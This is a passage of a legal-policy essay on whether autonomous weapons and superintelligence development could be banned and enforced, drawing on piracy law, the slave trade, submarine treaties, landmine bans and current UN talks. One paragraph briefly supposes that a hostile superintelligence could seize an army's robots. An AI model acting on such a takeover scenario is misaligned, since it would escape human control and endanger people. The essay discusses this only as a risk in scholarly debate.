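Neither kind of developer comes close to meeting the definition.

| Element of piracy | Armed group's workshop making autonomous drones | Company training a forbidden AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, detention or plunder | Missing until somebody uses a drone | Missing |
| Private ends | Disputed if the group has a political cause | Present if the company works for profit, doubtful if it works for a government |
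| By people on a private ship or aircraft | Missing | Missing |
| On the high seas or outside any state's jurisdiction | Missing | Missing |
| Against another ship or aircraft, if at sea | Missing | Missing |

Lawyers disagree about what "private ends" means. Some think the phrase excludes anyone with a political motive, which would exempt most armed groups. Others think it covers everyone who acts without a state's authority. An American appeals court took the second view in 2013, in a case about environmental activists who attacked Japanese whaling ships.

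A company could try to escape national law by putting its data center on a ship in the middle of the Pacific. That would not make it a pirate, because training a model is not an attack on another vessel. The ship's flag state would have jurisdiction over it, and if the ship had no flag, a warship could board it for that reason alone.

The workshop's owner could realistically meet the definition of piracy only by facilitating it. He would do so if he built drones for a gang, intending to help it attack tankers on the high seas, and the gang then attacked them. Another American appeals court held in 2013 that someone can be guilty of facilitating piracy without leaving land. But the owner would be guilty of helping particular pirates, whether or not his drones were autonomous.

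A new treaty could easily drop the requirement for a ship, but two other differences from piracy are harder to resolve. The first is that building a weapon is not an attack. The second is that a workshop or data center nearly always stands on the territory of a state with its own police and courts, whereas universal jurisdiction over pirates developed on the high seas, where no state was in charge.

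### Slave traders

Britain tried to extend the law of piracy to the slave trade. After banning its own slave trade in 1807, it began to seize foreign slave ships too. Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, argued that slave traders were enemies of humanity whom any state could prosecute, according to Securing Europe's *The ‘melancholy transaction’. Judging slavery and piracy in 1817*.

The test case was a French ship, *Le Louis*, which left Martinique in January 1816 to buy slaves in West Africa. A British cutter caught it in March near Cape Mesurado, in what is now Liberia. The French crew resisted, and eight British and three French sailors died. A British court in Sierra Leone condemned the ship. According to the High Court of Admiralty's *Le Louis*, Britain alleged a bargain for twelve slaves and claimed that the crew had "piratically killed" the eight British sailors.

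The owners appealed to London and won. The judge, Sir William Scott, detested the slave trade and said so in court. But in December 1817 he held that it was not piracy, because pirates attacked indiscriminately and alarmed everyone, while slavers confined their business to particular countries. Britain had to return the ship and "leave the foreigner to the justice of his own country". The owners' lawyer had gone further, arguing that the Royal Navy had behaved like pirates.

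If the fears about superintelligence are right, a company building it endangers every country at once. The company would then fit Scott's idea of piracy better than the slave trade did, although it means no harm. A drone maker that supplies one army fits less well, because it mainly frightens that army's enemies.

After *Le Louis*, Britain negotiated treaties with Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands on searching and seizing slave ships. An 1826 treaty with Brazil provided that, from 1830, slave trading by Brazilians would "be deemed and treated as piracy". Brazil mostly ignored it. When an arrangement for joint courts lapsed in 1845, the foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, asked Parliament to let British courts try the ships on their own. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he admitted that the treaty could not make the slave trade piracy under the law of nations. He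 argued instead that Brazil had agreed to treat it as piracy, and that Britain could therefore hold Brazil to the agreement.

Parliament had passed a similar act against Portuguese slave ships in 1839. It also covered any ship that could not prove its right to a flag (*Legislation on the slave trade*, pdavis.nl). According to an MP speaking in 1845, the Duke of Wellington had protested that such seizures might look like acts of hostility against Portugal (Hansard). Lord Palmerston, who had proposed the act, told the Commons in 1847 that Portugal and Brazil had refused to keep their commitments (Hansard).

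The effort to end the Brazilian slave trade eventually succeeded. In 1850 the Royal Navy pursued slave ships into Brazilian ports, and Brazil passed and enforced its own law against the trade. Imports of slaves fell from more than 50,000 a year in the late 1840s to about 3,000 in 1851. Historians still disagree about how much of the decline was due to Britain. But calling the trade "piracy" can't explain much of it, because the treaty had used that word for more than twenty years while the trade flourished.

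The early seizures also show what can happen when enforcement is profitable. From 1808 the British government gave captors £40 for each man they freed from a slave ship, £30 for each woman and £10 for each child. Naval captains had collected £191,100 by the middle of 1815. Merchants in Sierra Leone apparently rigged the auctions of captured ships to buy the ships cheaply. A government with the right to seize a rival's AI chips would have a similar temptation, since the chips would be extremely useful to it.

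### Submarines

The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed the *Treaty relating to the Use of Submarines and Noxious Gases in Warfare* in 1922. German submarines had sunk merchant ships without warning in the First World War, and the treaty restated the older rules. A warship could not attack a merchant ship unless the merchant ship refused a search or disobeyed orders after capture, and it had to move everyone on board to safety before destroying the ship. Anyone in a state's service who broke these rules would face trial "as if for an act of piracy" in any country where they were found, even if they had acted under orders.

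Treating submarine captains as pirates reversed the usual idea of piracy, since the captains attacked ships on their state's orders and pirates act without a state's authority. It shows that governments were once prepared, at least on paper, to apply the penalty for piracy to people who used a weapon unlawfully for their country.

But the five powers did not think they could create a new kind of piracy. According to Chandler Anderson's comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, *As if for an act of piracy*, they accepted during the negotiations that they could attach the piracy penalty to the rules on merchant ships because those rules were already part of the law of war. The treaty's total ban on using submarines against merchant shipping was new, and the powers agreed that they could not attach the penalty to it until other nations had accepted it as law, because an agreement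 among five states does not bind the rest.

A ban on developing autonomous weapons or superintelligence would be in the same position as the new rule. Under the reasoning of 1922, even if the United States and China agreed on a ban, they could not treat an Indian or French developer as a pirate until the ban had become general law.

The Washington Treaty on Submarines and Noxious Gases never took effect because France did not ratify it. States repeated its rules on merchant ships in 1930 and 1936 but left out the piracy clause. When the Nuremberg tribunal convicted the German admiral Karl Dönitz in 1946, it found that he had broken those rules but did not base his sentence on the violations, partly because the American navy had waged the same kind of submarine war in the Pacific.

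States invoked piracy again in 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, when unidentified submarines were sinking neutral merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The British and French governments knew that the submarines were mostly Italian. Nine states met at Nyon in Switzerland and within five days signed the *Nyon Agreement* (1937), whose preamble describes the sinkings as acts that states should justly treat as piracy. The signatories ordered their navies to counter-attack any submarine that unlawfully attacked a neutral merchant ship and, if possible, destroy it. The order also covered any submarine found near a recent attack if there were valid grounds for believing it guilty. Three days later, in the *Agreement supplementary to The Nyon Agreement* (1937), the signatories took similar measures against surface ships and aircraft.

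About 60 British and French destroyers did most of the patrolling. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, called the sinkings "gangster terrorism in the seas" and told radio listeners that he believed the piracy had stopped, according to the Hokitika Guardian's *Piracy Patrol* (1937). The patrols had not yet begun when he spoke, and the British and French governments knew that Italy had already paused its attacks, so it is hard to say how much the patrols achieved. They probably had some effect, because submarine activity returned when the navies relaxed the patrols in January 1938, and the navies had to resume them in February. The attackers also switched to aircraft.

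The Nyon Agreement is the best precedent for the strong version, because it authorised force and seems to have worked. The piracy label mattered mainly for diplomacy. By blaming pirates, Britain and France could threaten to sink Italian submarines without accusing Italy, and Italy could stop its attacks without admitting anything. It even joined the patrols in November. A government might one day find it useful to blame a "rogue company" for a project that everyone knows a rival state is running.

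The precedent is narrow, however. The Nyon powers fired on submarines that attacked ships, but did not bomb the shipyards that built them. They operated on the high seas and, with permission, in each other's waters. Under the 1982 definition, an Italian navy submarine would count as a pirate ship only if its crew had mutinied.

### A crime of developing weapons

The closest model for punishing the makers of autonomous weapons is a draft treaty on biological and chemical weapons. The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group run by the biologist Matthew Meselson and the chemical weapons expert Julian Robinson, wrote it in the late 1990s to close a legal gap that lets a weapons chemist travel abroad without being prosecuted. The group wanted to make work on these weapons an international crime "like piracy or aircraft hijacking", and wrote that offenders would be *hostes humani generis* (enemies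 of all mankind).

The *Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Developing ... Biological or Chemical Weapons*, by Crawford, Dugard and colleagues, would make it a crime for any person knowingly to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use such a weapon, or to build a factory intended for making one. It would also be a crime to help with, order or attempt any of these acts, or to threaten to use the weapons. "Person" includes companies where national law allows courts to convict them.

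A member state that found a suspect on its territory would have to extradite him or send the case to its own prosecutors, wherever he came from and wherever he did the work. He could plead that he reasonably believed his work was lawful, but not that he acted for his government or under orders. No state could refuse extradition by calling the crime political, though it could refuse if it had substantial grounds to think that the request was really motivated by his race, religion, nationality or politics. States would take disputes about the treaty's meaning to arbitration and, if that failed, to the International Court of Justice.

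The draft is a mild version of the idea, since it gives no one the right to seize the chemist in the country where he works. The Netherlands presented it to a European Union working group in January 2002, and the British government listed the idea among its options that April, but it remains a draft.

The Harvard Sussex draft convention would take a lot of work to adapt to AI. It would add criminal penalties for individuals to bans on chemical and biological weapons that most states had already accepted. No such ban exists for autonomous weapons. If some states made developing them a crime, an engineer at an American drone company could be arrested on a trip to Vienna for work that his own government had ordered and paid for.

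The draft also depends on purpose, since a germ culture counts as a weapon if its type and quantity have no peaceful justification. The OPCW's earlier *CBW Criminalisation and Universal Jurisdiction* (2001) used "hostile intent" as the test. A test based on purpose could work for some autonomous weapons, since software that lets a drone choose which soldier to kill has a fairly obvious purpose. It would fail badly for superintelligence, because most developers say, and probably believe, that they want to cure diseases and make everyone rich. A criminal law against superintelligence would instead need a limit on the size of training runs, like those in the draft treaties.

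Pearce addresses the same gap as the Harvard Sussex drafters and looks to the International Criminal Court. He writes about artificial general intelligence, which he treats as a possible threat to human existence. He doesn't mention pirates or propose force. He worries that a company banned from dangerous work in one country could do it in another and still profit from it in the first. To prevent this, he wants some international oversight and a penalty, and he points to the European Union's AI Act, which allows a fine of 35 million euros for a prohibited system.

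He thinks the Court offers two useful rules. The first, complementarity, means the Court takes a case only when national courts are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly. The second, set out in detail in its statute, is that member states must help with arrests and evidence, which would matter if a company had its offices in one country, its chips in another and its researchers in a third.

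Pearce concedes that the Court tries people, not companies, and that the crimes it tries may well seem far more heinous than breaking a limit on AI development. He also thinks states are unlikely to put dangerous AI under an international criminal court. The Court also lacks universal jurisdiction. Unless the Security Council refers a case, it can generally try only crimes committed on the territory of a member state or by a member's nationals. The United States and China, where companies build the most advanced AI, are not members, so a court on this model would have little power over most of the people it was meant to deter.

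### Kontorovich's objection

The legal scholar Eugene Kontorovich argues in *The Piracy Analogy* (2004) that the law did not single out pirates because they were so wicked. Anyone who compares a weapons developer to a pirate assumes that it did, and courts had relied on the same assumption for decades. When Israel tried Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, for example, its Supreme Court reasoned that the basis for letting any state try pirates also covered genocide.

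Kontorovich's main evidence is privateering. Until the nineteenth century, governments licensed private captains to rob enemy merchant ships and often took a share of the loot. He argues that if people had thought robbery at sea was among the worst crimes, maritime nations would not all have sold licences for it. He adds that people have long regarded atrocities in war as worse than theft, yet the old law did not let states with no connection to those atrocities try them. He considers the phrase "enemy of all mankind" a legal fiction that only restates the conclusion that any state may prosecute.

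Kontorovich is less sure what the real reason for universal jurisdiction over pirates was. It may have been an accident that survived because hardly anyone tested it. One historian found fewer than five cases in three hundred years that relied on it, though Kontorovich suspects that others went unrecorded. He thinks a more promising explanation is that pirates had no government behind them, so a country that hanged one was unlikely to start a quarrel with another country. Pirate crews and their victims also came from so many countries that it was convenient to let any country try the pirates.

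Large AI companies are hard to treat as pirates because they have governments behind them. Such a company pays taxes, obeys local law and may supply the army, and its government will object strongly if a foreign court imprisons its engineers. Legally it looks more like a privateer, a private ship licensed by a government to attack enemy shipping. An arms company with a government contract for autonomous drones looks even more like one. Privateering ended largely because governments agreed, in the Paris Declaration of 1856, to stop issuing the licences, which suggests putting pressure on governments.

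Kontorovich's warning about conflict has held up reasonably well. One of his examples was a Belgian case against Ariel Sharon, the Israeli prime minister, over killings in Lebanon. Belgium also received complaints against American leaders. In 2003 the American defense secretary threatened to block money for NATO's new headquarters in Brussels, and within months Belgium had repealed the law that allowed these cases. Kontorovich's later article, *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction*, finds that states mostly use such jurisdiction to protect their domestic interests. A state with an AI industry would have an interest in prosecuting rival developers.

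His objection is much weaker against armed groups. He suggests that universal jurisdiction could suit militias in countries where government has collapsed, and terrorists without clear ties to any state, if their victims come from many countries. A workshop run by such a group could qualify if it exported its drones widely, but probably not if it only armed a local rebellion.

Chadwick (2019), in *Theorising Universal Jurisdiction*, replies that people did come to see piracy as heinous. European kings had tolerated pirates as a reserve for the next war, but attitudes hardened around 1700. At Captain Kidd's trial in 1701, the court heard pirates denounced as enemies of all mankind. In 1705 a Scottish court trying an English captain, Thomas Green, declared that all mankind had an interest in pursuing them. Chadwick argues that pirates seemed to threaten trade and the state, and that these attitudes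 later shaped the modern treaty. In his view, universal jurisdiction protects whatever the world values most at a given time, so it could extend to new crimes.

Chadwick is probably right that the language changed, but the two trials he cites are awkward evidence. Kidd was a privateer with a royal commission, and he argued that the ship he took was a lawful prize because it carried a French pass. The dispute was about his permit, as Kontorovich would expect. Green was very likely innocent. The Scots hanged him during a bitter quarrel with England, which the case made worse. His trial illustrates what can go wrong when one country's court tries another country's captain in the name of all mankind.

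A better reply is that new international crimes don't need to be based on piracy. Since 1970 states have made treaties requiring members to prosecute or extradite people suspected of hijacking, hostage-taking, theft of nuclear material or torture. Britain relied on the torture treaty when Spain asked it to hand over Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. Members of such a treaty have agreed in advance that other members may prosecute their citizens, so they have less reason to take offence when it happens. Kontorovich himself allows that someone may yet justify universal jurisdiction on other grounds. A treaty would still not settle what to do about developers from countries that don't join.

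Kontorovich also notes in passing that if pirates really had been the enemies of all mankind, universal jurisdiction would have been unnecessary, because ordinary law lets a state prosecute people abroad who attack its interests. This point helps the case against superintelligence more than any comparison with pirates. Someone who believes that a training run in another country could kill everybody can argue that every state is a potential victim with its own claim. Kontorovich would presumably object, since he also warns that claims based on diffuse or indirect harm could let almost any state prosecute almost anything. The argument is also only as strong as the forecast of danger behind it. And it doesn't support a general ban on autonomous weapons, because a drone factory in Ukraine, for example, poses no threat to Peru.

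### Trying a developer and attacking one

The mild version is worth having if states can first agree on what to forbid. Its main effect would probably be on people who are never tried. AI researchers travel often, and many live outside their country of birth. A researcher who could never again visit Europe without risking arrest might choose another job, and a company might struggle to recruit. For autonomous weapons, the law could deter a programmer or parts dealer in another country from supplying a militia.

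Prosecution would do little against a developer who stays at home under a friendly government. It is also slow. If a company is months away from a system that could kill everyone, a warrant for its chief executive would offer little protection, and nobody would be left to hold a trial if the system did kill everyone.

The real argument for the strong version comes from the supposed urgency of the danger. Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft, which also covers private developers, rests on self-defence, and the law of piracy would add little to it. Piracy law lets a navy seize a ship where no state is sovereign, whereas an airstrike on a data center destroys property on another state's territory. Even when foreign navies fought real pirates in Somalia's waters and on its land, they had the Security Council's authority and the Somali government's consent.

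The pirate label could also do harm. Kontorovich notes that the old law let a captain hang pirates at sea without a trial. Modern law no longer allows this, but a government that has publicly called some programmers enemies of mankind may find it easier to kill them than to arrest them. Most of those programmers would be ordinary employees who could reasonably think their work was legal. Under the Harvard Sussex draft, that belief would be a defence in court, but a programmer killed in an airstrike would have no chance to raise it.

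## The case for a ban without force, and the case for no ban

The people who campaign hardest against autonomous weapons want to ban them through an ordinary treaty, without military force. Its members would pass criminal laws, restrict exports, report to one another and meet periodically to discuss violations. The campaigners hope public disgust will prevent many of the violations that these measures don't. Other writers and several powerful governments oppose any ban, because they think the weapons can be lawful and useful, or that armies will build them even if a treaty forbids it.

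Both camps write almost entirely about autonomous weapons, so someone could agree with either and still support airstrikes on data centers to stop superintelligence.

### What the campaigners would forbid

In 2019 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic drew up the elements of a treaty for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* explains that countries joining the treaty would have a general duty to keep "meaningful human control over the use of force". They could not develop, produce or use weapons that always operate without such control, or weapons that pick out people using data such as weight, heat or sound. Other weapons that select targets from sensor data would stay legal if people kept control of them. A ship's anti-missile gun might meet that condition, but the drones that killed soldiers near Bakhmut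 probably would not, if their maker described them accurately.

The Red Cross (ICRC) takes a similar line in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), but says more bluntly that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons." It also appeals to manufacturers, arguing that clear rules would spare them costly redesigns.

Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, wants to ban all autonomous weapons. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, she argues that nobody can predict whom a learning program will kill, and that a machine has no conscience to consult before it kills. She endorses a standard by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, under which a human must understand the situation around each attack, be able to notice changes, and have the time to think and the power to call the attack off. The Phalanx gun would fail this standard because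 it was built for situations in which sailors have no time to think.

Part of her case depends on weapons that keep learning after launch and override their original limits. No one has shown publicly that the drones in Ukraine do this. Their software can still make mistakes that its programmers did not foresee, but that is a weaker objection than the one she raises.

Human Rights Watch would make development an offence, as the proposals for force do, and differs from them only on how to respond to an offender. Diplomats have not agreed even to make development an offence. The experts' report of September 2026 dropped earlier references to the design and development of weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which lists Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

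Four days before the November conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The conference produced no commitment to binding rules, and some campaigners now want to pursue them outside the CCW. Løvold, of the advocacy group Lex International, wrote afterwards that states serious about protecting people would have to seek rules elsewhere.

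### Enforcement without force

Campaigners against landmines took that route in the 1990s. In 1996, the CCW parties agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban outside the Convention, where no single state could block it. In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty.

Each member must destroy its stockpile, report every year on what it has left, and make it a crime for people under its control to break the ban. A member that suspects another can ask for an explanation. If the answer does not satisfy the others, a majority can send a team of experts to investigate. The members never sent a team in the treaty's first 25 years. The treaty does not authorise anybody to use force.

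None of this applies to a state that never joins the treaty. Human Rights Watch argues that a clear prohibition still creates a stigma, which can influence "even states not party and non-state actors".

Members can also refuse to trade with outsiders. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to sell certain chemicals to countries that have not joined, which gives a country with a chemical industry a reason to sign. Restricting trade would be harder with drones because so many of their parts are ordinary electronics. The Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia carried an Nvidia chip, even though Western governments had by then restricted chip sales to Russia for more than four years.

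The Red Cross relies on the law of armed conflict, which already binds every state, and wants new rules in place before the weapons spread. It expects armed groups and criminals to acquire them too. Its proposal would give governments a clearer standard for condemning anyone who stays outside the new rules, but no new way to stop them.

O'Connell thinks the fundamental rules against killing bind everyone, so a state would not escape them by refusing to sign a treaty. But she also reads the UN Charter's exception for self-defence narrowly, which limits how other states could enforce a ban. On her reading, a state may use force only in response to a significant armed attack, and only against the state responsible. Building a weapon would not count as such an attack. She also rejects the disputed unwilling-or-unable test, under which a state may strike a private group abroad if the host state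 will not or cannot stop it, because the test depends on the attacker's own opinion.

These two positions are consistent. One of O'Connell's reasons for a ban is that autonomous weapons might start an unlawful war. On her view, a government would also start an unlawful war if it bombed a laboratory because of what its engineers might build.

She also calls these systems potential weapons of mass destruction, however, and does not expect the Security Council to authorise a major intervention for the foreseeable future. Under her position, if a state outside the treaty built such a weapon, other states would have to wait for it to attack. Waiting is bearable with today's drones, but it would be much harder to accept if someone were building a swarm that could kill a city's population, or the superintelligence that Yudkowsky fears.

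### Landmines and blinding lasers

Landmines are a better test of what stigma can do, because armies had used them for decades and valued them. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Over 50 countries once produced landmines, and only about a dozen still do or reserve the right to.

The treaty seems to have also affected countries and armed groups outside it. The United States never joined, but it used hardly any anti-personnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty explains only part of this restraint, since the United States had stopped exporting the mines in 1992, before the treaty existed. Dozens of armed groups, which cannot join a treaty between states, have signed a separate pledge not to use the mines.

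Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from roughly 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013. They have since risen to around 6,000 a year, mostly because of new wars.

The mine ban has done worse where governments are frightened. Russia, which never joined, has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine is a member, but it accepted American mines in 2024 and said in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a member leave during a war. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 and had left by February 2026. They followed the treaty's rules for leaving, and their allies mostly sympathised.

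So stigma worked on most countries most of the time, but failed along the border where governments thought they might need the mines. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to stigmatise autonomous weapons during a drone war. A threat of force probably would not have helped either, because no country would have bombed Finland for buying landmines.

Treaty members may also fight over violations even when the treaty does not authorize force. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member of the mine ban treaty, of laying new mines along their disputed border. Cambodia denied it, and within days the two countries were at war. The quarrel was mainly about territory, but the accusation made it worse. In November Thailand suspended a peace agreement after another mine injured its soldiers.

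Campaigners prefer to cite the early ban on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995. Eberechukwu Owuamanam, a Jesuit humanitarian worker from Nigeria, thinks autonomous weapons are now at the same stage, with armies having used them in isolated cases but "not yet everywhere" (Owuamanam, 2026). The Red Cross also cites the laser ban as proof that early action works.

As far as anyone knows, the ban on blinding lasers has held. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser in 1995, and China apparently stopped making a portable one it had offered for sale that year. But armies gave up very little, because a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot them instead, and lasers that guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily remained legal. Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers are a narrower class of weapon than autonomous weapons. Autonomous drones, by contrast, are useful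 because they keep working when the enemy jams the radio link, and no obvious substitute does that as cheaply.

A ban without force therefore looks most promising for weapons that armies do not need. It could plausibly keep autonomous weapons out of police forces, discourage open sales to militias, and make most governments wary of weapons that target people by body heat. It probably would not persuade Russia or Ukraine to give up drones that help them hold trenches.

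### Autonomy in small steps

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman made one of the best-known arguments against a ban. They argued that weapons become autonomous gradually, for the same reasons that cars and trading software do.

They imagine a small armed robot scouting ahead of infantry in a town. At first, when it spots what looks like an enemy weapon, it asks a soldier whether to fire. In the next version, it fires unless the soldier vetoes the attack. Later it fires by itself, and asks permission only if it expects harm to civilians above a set level. Each change is small and has a sensible purpose, such as protecting the soldiers. The enemy can also jam the robot's link to its operator, and one solution is to let it work without the link, as drone makers in Ukraine have since done.

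If weapons develop this way, it is hard to say when a lawful project becomes a forbidden one. The change from "fire unless vetoed" to "fire" could be a software setting, and a state enforcing a ban by force might go to war over it. An engineer could alter the setting in minutes and change it back before an inspector arrived.

Anderson and Waxman's argument that autonomy is a matter of degree does not refute every ban. Drunkenness is also a matter of degree, and countries still set a limit for drivers, but a driver just over it gets a fine. An unclear limit does little harm when the penalty is an awkward question at a review meeting, but a great deal when it is an airstrike. Their argument therefore weakens the proposals for force more than the treaty they were attacking.

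They also think a ban could lead to more civilian deaths by preventing armies from developing more precise weapons. The US government has made the same argument in Geneva. In a statement that O'Connell quotes, it said that new systems could "reduce the risk of civilian casualties" and that states should encourage them rather than "stigmatize or ban" them.

O'Connell replies that this concerns only how an army fights, and ignores whether it had any right to start fighting. She is right, but a weapon that spared civilians would still be worth having in a lawful war of self-defence. The Red Cross has a better reply, pointing out that recent wars between technologically advanced forces have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation", whatever the makers of the weapons promised. Even this does not settle much, because armies with precise weapons can still choose to flatten a neighbourhood.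 There is not yet enough evidence to say whether autonomous weapons kill more civilians or fewer.

Anderson and Waxman expect somebody, perhaps in China or Russia, to sell a crude machine that shoots at whoever is shooting and cannot detect civilians nearby. They would consider this weapon illegal, but they think other armies would need faster and more autonomous defences against it, so a ban that only the careful countries obeyed would leave those countries worse off.

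Their alternative is for states to share more about how they carry out Article 36 reviews and let common standards develop. This depends on each state reviewing its own weapons honestly.

### Bogosian's defence of AI weapons

Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, defended autonomous weapons in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was responding to an August 2017 call for a ban by Elon Musk and more than 100 experts. He disclosed that he had begun work on a research proposal for the US Army.

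Bogosian thinks philosophers have a romantic idea of how soldiers kill. Infantry often fire at a position to keep the enemy's heads down, without choosing anyone in particular. In an artillery strike, an observer requests fire, a separate team checks the coordinates, and the gun crew fires at an angle someone else calculated. Nobody in the chain considers whether the killing is moral. When innocent people die, the blame often falls on the commander whose procedures were bad, and Bogosian thinks it could fall on an engineer in the same way.

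This is a good answer to the claim that human soldiers deliberate over each death, but it is less convincing about blame. A commander answers to a military court, whereas the engineer may be a civilian at a company several subcontracts removed from the military, and states have no settled practice of prosecuting such people.

Bogosian also addresses the worry that governments will fight more wars if they can send machines instead of soldiers. Suppose civilians make up half of all war deaths and machines replace all the soldiers. Each war would then kill half as many people, so the number of wars would have to more than double before total deaths rose. In his model, deaths rise only if governments consider losing soldiers so much worse than losing comparable machines that the difference exceeds a third of the total cost of war. He admits that total deaths could rise or fall.

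The model assumes that a war between machines kills as many civilians as a war between soldiers, and nobody knows whether that is true. It also barely covers wars in which only one side has machines. Owuamanam worries most about that case, because he expects powerful countries to use the weapons first against people who can neither build nor counter them.

On escalation, Bogosian points out that a government can pay compensation for a destroyed machine, but not for a dead soldier. A clash between two robot patrols might therefore be easier to settle than one in which people died. This is plausible, although the machines could also turn a misunderstanding into a battle before the two governments had time to talk.

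A commenter objected that autonomous weapons could become the cheapest way for terrorists to kill large numbers of people. Bogosian answered that bullets are already cheap, and the commenter replied that the main cost of shooting people is labour. The commenter's argument is stronger. A gunman can attack only one place at a time, so attacking many places at once takes many recruits, but a small group could do it with a thousand working drones.

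Bogosian hoped that armies would be good places to make AI safe, because people building machines that kill would demand at least as much safety and reliability as anyone else. That hope looked more reasonable in 2017. In September 2025 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". His AI strategy of January 2026 called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, according to Volpi Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

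Bogosian also considers whether a hostile superintelligence could take over an army's robots. He thinks it could, but that banning the robots would make little difference because the superintelligence would have so many other routes to power.

### The governments that would have to enforce a ban

Israel, the United States and Russia oppose legally binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The American government largely wants each state to set its own controls within humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing the Guardian. The American directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require manual control of the weapon.

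In February 2026 the Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from military contracts. Anthropic had refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, at least until it could be sure the weapons would not hit civilians or friendly troops. The US government is unlikely to treat companies that develop such weapons as pirates when it has penalised one for refusing to help.

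Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. One of its diplomats told the UN in May 2023 that many delegations cared most about human control, and that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different".

China has sometimes supported a ban, but a very narrow one. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. Its working paper that year described such weapons as machines that nobody can switch off, that kill regardless of the target and that teach themselves new abilities, so the ban would cover weapons that few generals would want. According to Volpi Hiebert, Georgetown University researchers studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found that the army was working on AI to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

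According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021), India joined Russia, the United States and Israel in blocking negotiations in 2021. India also voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Ukraine has the most pressing reason to build such weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous drones were a logical and inevitable next step.

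Even voluntary promises have become hard to get. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The United States, China, Russia and Israel did not sign.

This leaves almost nobody to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons by force. The United States, China and Russia account for just over half of world military spending, by Owuamanam's figures. Each can also veto any Security Council decision to act against it. The seven countries that pushed hardest for a treaty include Ireland, New Zealand and Panama, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and Panama has no army.

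If a great power used force in the name of such a ban, it would most likely attack a weaker enemy's drone factory while keeping its own open. Other governments would then have good reason to see the ban as a pretext, which would weaken the stigma that campaigners rely on.

The disagreements between all these camps, and with the people who would use force against superintelligence, come down to a few questions:

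- Can building a weapon, before anyone has used it, ever give another state a legal right to attack?
- May a state go after a private developer on another country's territory without that country's consent?
- Can outsiders tell a forbidden project from a permitted one, when the difference may be a software setting or the size of a training run?
- When states have used force against weapons programs in the past, did the programs end, or did their owners hide them and try harder?
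- Would a public threat of force stop people from building these systems, or start wars that would not otherwise have happened?

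## Whether international law allows force against a state for building a weapon

No treaty bans building autonomous weapons or superintelligence, so a government that bombed a state for building them would have to claim self-defence, get Security Council authorization, or show that the state had agreed in advance to such an attack. Each of these can make force lawful, but none applies easily to a weapon that is still being built.

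### The ban on force and on threats of force

The UN Charter's ban on "the threat or use of force", in Article 2(4), covers a single airstrike as well as an invasion. No general rule of international law forbids a state to build up an arsenal. The leading authority on this is a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, which had mined Nicaragua's ports, attacked its oil installations and armed the contra rebels. The American government argued, among other complaints, that Nicaragua had armed itself excessively and that this proved its aggressive intent.

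In paragraph 269 of its judgment of June 1986, the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, called the United States' complaint about Nicaragua's military build-up irrelevant. It held that no rule of international law limits a state's "level of armaments" except rules that the state has accepted "by treaty or otherwise", and that this principle applies to every state. A country that has accepted no limit on drones or AI may therefore build as much of either as it likes, even if this alarms its neighbours.

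In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's armaments only where that state has accepted the limit. The Court gave the point one short paragraph and never heard the American side, because the United States had withdrawn from the case in January 1985. The judges were also thinking of tanks and troops, not a machine that might kill everyone by accident. Still, few lawyers dispute the rule. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the Court found no comprehensive ban even on using nuclear weapons, let alone on owning them.

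The ban on threats could make it unlawful even to declare a *casus belli*. In the same 1996 opinion, the Court said that threatening to use force is unlawful wherever using it would be. If bombing a country for building a certain AI system would be unlawful, a government that announced it would do so might therefore break the Charter even if it never attacked.

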